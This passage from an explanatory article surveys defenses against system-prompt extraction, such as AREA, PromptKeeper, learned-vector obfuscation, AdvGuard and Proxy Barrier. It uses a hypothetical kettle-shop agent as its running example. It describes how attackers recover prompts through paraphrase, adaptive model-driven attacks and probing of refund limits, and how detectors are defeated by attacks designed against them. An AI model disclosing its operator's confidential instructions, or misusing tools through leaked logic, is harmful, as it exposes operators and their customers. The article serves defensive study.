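Yang and colleagues based their defense, AREA, on this finding. It keeps the readable system prompt and the instruction against disclosure, then adds a few learned vectors after them. Training adjusts only these vectors, and aims to increase the model's attention to the instruction as it begins a reply, make it give a set refusal when attacked, and keep ordinary answers close to what they were.

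AREA's leakage scores ranged from 1.4 to 2.1, compared with 4.7 to 6.1 for a written instruction alone. Its two usability scores were on average 33% to 45% higher than those of PromptObfuscation and SysVec, depending on the model. These results don't prove that attention drift causes leaks, because the training also teaches the model to refuse.

Further tests of AREA covered three agents: one with a distinctive personality, one with many complex rules and one that retrieved documents. AREA reduced leakage in all three while largely preserving their behavior. PromptObfuscation reliably preserved only the behavior of the agent with the distinctive personality, which is a serious drawback for a shop whose prompt consists mostly of rules.

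Training AREA's vectors takes about nine minutes per system prompt on one high-end graphics chip, but it requires access to the model's weights. The kettle shop could use AREA with a model it runs itself. If it rents a model through an API, only the company running the model could add AREA, and that company would have to train new vectors whenever the shop changed its prompt.

Yang and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how AREA works. Four kinds of attack designed to defeat it got leakage scores of 1.0 to 1.3. The researchers then had a language model repeatedly revise its attacks in response to AREA's replies. When they used the true prompt to pick the best attempts, similarity in meaning rose to about 0.67 after 90 rounds, within the range of 0.61 to 0.75 for undefended applications in the test of targeted attacks. The leaks were mostly paraphrases and summaries. An outsider couldn't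 select attempts this way, but a paraphrase of the shop's refund rules would be enough for a dishonest customer. Different training settings restored some of the protection.

### Checking each reply

An operator can let the model write freely and check each reply before the customer sees it. The simplest check looks for text copied from the prompt. Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested a filter that looks for five-token sequences from the prompt and found it insufficient. A translation or paraphrase can reveal every rule in the prompt without repeating any five-token sequence from it.

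PromptKeeper instead tests whether a reply depends on the prompt. For a reply of n tokens, it calculates approximately

M = (1/n) Σ log P(token | prompt, question, earlier tokens)

If the reply copies the prompt, the model can predict nearly every token and M is close to zero. For example, M is −0.11 if every token has a probability of 0.9, and −1.20 if every token has a probability of 0.3. The operator collects values of M in advance for replies that reveal the prompt and for replies written without it, and fits a bell curve to each group. PromptKeeper compares each new reply's M with the two curves. The operator also sets the share of leaks the test may miss, which was 5% in the main experiments.

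If PromptKeeper detects a leak, it discards the reply and has the model write another using a dummy prompt, which is similar in length to the real one but contains only general instructions. Jiang and colleagues chose this over a refusal because a refusal would confirm that the discarded reply had revealed something.

One demonstration used an email assistant whose prompt set a limit of 100 words. One version of the defense returned nothing when it detected a leak. An attacker who tested different numbers got blank replies near 100 and normal replies elsewhere, which revealed roughly where the limit was. When the defense regenerated the reply instead, this difference disappeared. The demonstration covered only one prompt, so it doesn't measure how often refusals leak.

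Regeneration has the same purpose as OpenSSL's identical error messages, which still left a telltale difference in response time. PromptKeeper may have the same weakness, because it has to write a second reply after detecting a leak. The new reply may also ignore the shop's rules and tone. Either difference could reveal that PromptKeeper had replaced the original reply, but Jiang and colleagues didn't test whether an attacker could use them. In cryptography, authenticating a message before decrypting it removes the problem. An agent can't do the equivalent, because it has to use its prompt to answer.

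On average, PromptKeeper hid the prompt almost completely. The scores below, out of 100, measure how similar the text attackers recovered was to the original prompt when Llama 3.1 was given real prompts from the GPT Store.

| Attack | No defense | PromptKeeper | No system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for the prompt | 91.0 | 73.1 | 73.2 |
| Reconstruction from ordinary answers | 90.9 | 85.0 | 83.0 |

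The results were much worse for the most successful request for a prompt, where the score for shared words was 70.9 out of 100, compared with 30.3 when the model had no prompt. We should expect some failures if the test may miss 5% of leaks. If each leak has an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who can produce 14 leaking replies is more likely than not to receive at least one.

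Jiang and colleagues also found that PromptKeeper preserved the applications' normal behavior well, but LeakBench found a substantial loss. Yang and colleagues explain that ordinary answers in realistic applications vary more than PromptKeeper allows for, which causes more false alarms. Each false alarm replaces a useful answer with one written without the shop's instructions. The check also needs the complete reply and its token probabilities, so an operator that uses it can't show the reply word by word as the model writes it.

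### Replacing the readable prompt

*Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models*, presented at a security conference in 2025, introduced the learned-vector defense in LeakBench. The defense searches for a representation that makes the model behave as it did with the original prompt but contains no information about the prompt's wording. The evaluation included three attempts to recover the prompt from the representation. SysVec adds its vectors inside the model instead of at the input.

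ProxyPrompt, also from 2025, replaces the prompt with an optimized proxy, according to *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026). The proxy is meant to give ordinary users the same service without revealing the original wording to an outsider who extracts the proxy.

Removing the readable text makes it much harder for a model to copy the prompt word for word, but it can't hide what the prompt does, because the replacement is supposed to have the same effects. If the vectors reproduce the kettle shop's refund rule perfectly, someone can still find the limit with four well-chosen claims. A bad reproduction may make the limit harder to find, but it will also give honest customers the wrong refunds. The loss of usability in LeakBench suggests that current methods are still some way from a perfect reproduction.

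AREA and the four defenses that only add text leave the original prompt in place, which makes it easier to maintain because staff can read a written rule and correct it. With learned vectors, the shop would have to keep a readable copy elsewhere, edit it, and retrain the vectors.

### Watching for suspicious questions

Other defenses try to stop an attack before it reaches the agent. *Proxy Barrier* sends each message to a second model instructed only to repeat it. If the second model does anything else, the message probably contains instructions that could also divert the agent, so the system blocks it. The paper reports effectiveness of up to 98.8%.

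Nayan and colleagues' system, AdvGuard, also examines how messages relate to one another. A classifier first checks each message for an obvious attempt to extract the prompt. AdvGuard then links the message to the most similar earlier one in the session, if the two are similar enough. An attacker who keeps rewording a request creates a growing cluster of linked messages. A neural network examines unusually large clusters to distinguish attacks from ordinary work, such as repeatedly editing a document.

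In tests that mixed attacks with harmless questions, AdvGuard caught 91% to 100% of the attack messages and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the harmless ones. It caught at least 94% of the messages from LeakAgent, an automated attacker, while two established filters caught about 35% and 71%. When LeakAgent and another adaptive attack could respond to AdvGuard's decisions, they recovered the complete prompt in at most 9% of cases. AdvGuard's average delay was 33 milliseconds.

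Even with a false-positive rate of 3.4%, most of AdvGuard's warnings could be false if attacks are rare. Suppose the kettle shop receives 10,000 messages, of which ten are attacks. AdvGuard would flag about 340 harmless messages along with the ten attacks, so only about 3% of its warnings would be correct. Nayan and colleagues' mixed tests had one attack message for every nine harmless ones, which makes the warnings look far more reliable than they would be at a shop with few attackers.

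AdvGuard and Proxy Barrier don't use the protected prompt to decide what to block, so their blocks can't reveal whether a guess matched it, which is the condition Shmatikov gives for safe denials in databases. But neither system can recognize an outsider who asks only questions that a customer might ask. AdvGuard's cluster analysis starts only after a few dozen related messages, so it can't protect an agent that discloses its prompt at the first request; only the classifier can. Nayan and colleagues exclude side channels and attackers who spread their questions over several accounts.

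An attacker who knows how a detector works may be able to avoid it. *The Model's Tell* (2026) tested its detector, LeakGauge, against an attacker who had access to the model's weights and optimized against the detector's main test. LeakGauge caught only 8% of successful leaks, and 27.5% of all attacks leaked the prompt undetected. An ordinary customer doesn't have this access, but the result shows how far a detector's performance can fall when attacks are designed for it. The adaptive attackers used to test AdvGuard learned from its responses, but their methods were older than AdvGuard and not designed to defeat it.

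### Hiding signals and limiting queries

An operator can also hide token probabilities and the model's reasoning from outsiders. Token probabilities greatly improve prompt inversion, and the reasoning may discuss the rules directly. In Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments, both greatly reduced the number of queries that attacks needed. But hiding them doesn't stop an agent from stating its prompt in the answer. Separate caches, false connections between agents and fresh markers likewise protect only against particular attacks.

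Capping the number of queries works best when each query reveals little. The shop's refund limit has 16 possible values. If the shop allows only two claims, an outsider can narrow these down to four, and a third claim would leave two. This assumes that customers don't compare results and nobody can open a second account. An honest customer with a third faulty kettle would also need another way to claim.

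The same limit does little to protect an agent that readily discloses its instructions. Zheng and colleagues report that 33 of their 41 models responded to a single direct question about themselves, although some of those answers may have been confabulated. In their test on Claude Sonnet 4, a plain request did as well with three attempts as with ten. JustAsk's similarity score was 0.13 lower with three attempts than with ten, so a limit of three would have reduced JustAsk's advantage over the plain request without preventing the leak.

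These restrictions also affect people with good reasons to examine an agent. A strict limit would make it harder for customers to detect unannounced changes to a service, since White and colleagues' method for recognizing an agent is much less accurate with five conversations than with 50. Auditors who test for ideological bias also need to ask the same questions repeatedly, as Yang and colleagues did for their survey of applications. An operator could give approved auditors more access, but it would then choose who may check its work.

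### Keeping secrets out of the model

The most reliable way to protect a password is never to give it to the model. If the kettle shop keeps the staff override code in its login system, the agent can't reveal any of the code's 35.7 bits, however the outsider questions it. The travel planner that exposed its map key could have kept the key in the program that contacts the map service. The model would send that program a route request, and the program would add the key without passing it to the model.

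Access decisions belong in ordinary code for the same reason. Yang and colleagues cite a vulnerability in Windsurf, an AI code editor, that let attackers use leaked prompt logic to misuse a poorly protected tool and obtain configuration files containing secrets. The underlying problem was that the tool didn't check what it was allowed to read, though hiding the prompt better would have made the attack harder. At the kettle shop, the order-lookup tool should take the customer's identity from the login system and return only that customer's orders, even if someone persuades the agent to request others.

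The shop can also remove some business secrets from the prompt. It tells its agent never to name the factory that makes the kettles, but that rule can be written without the factory's name. If the documents the agent can search also omit the name, the agent can't leak it from anything it reads. The agent then can't answer legitimate questions that depend on the name, so the shop would need to pass those to staff.

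The refund limit is harder to hide, because it shows in the shop's decisions even if only the code contains it. Competitors can also still observe and imitate the agent's tone, the subjects it declines and the order in which it does things. The model needs the tool schemas to call its tools, so the schemas may leak too. Because the credentials and permission checks are elsewhere, an outsider who obtains all of this still can't use the override code or read another customer's orders. To catch false claims kept just below the refund limit, the shop has to check whether the kettles leaked.
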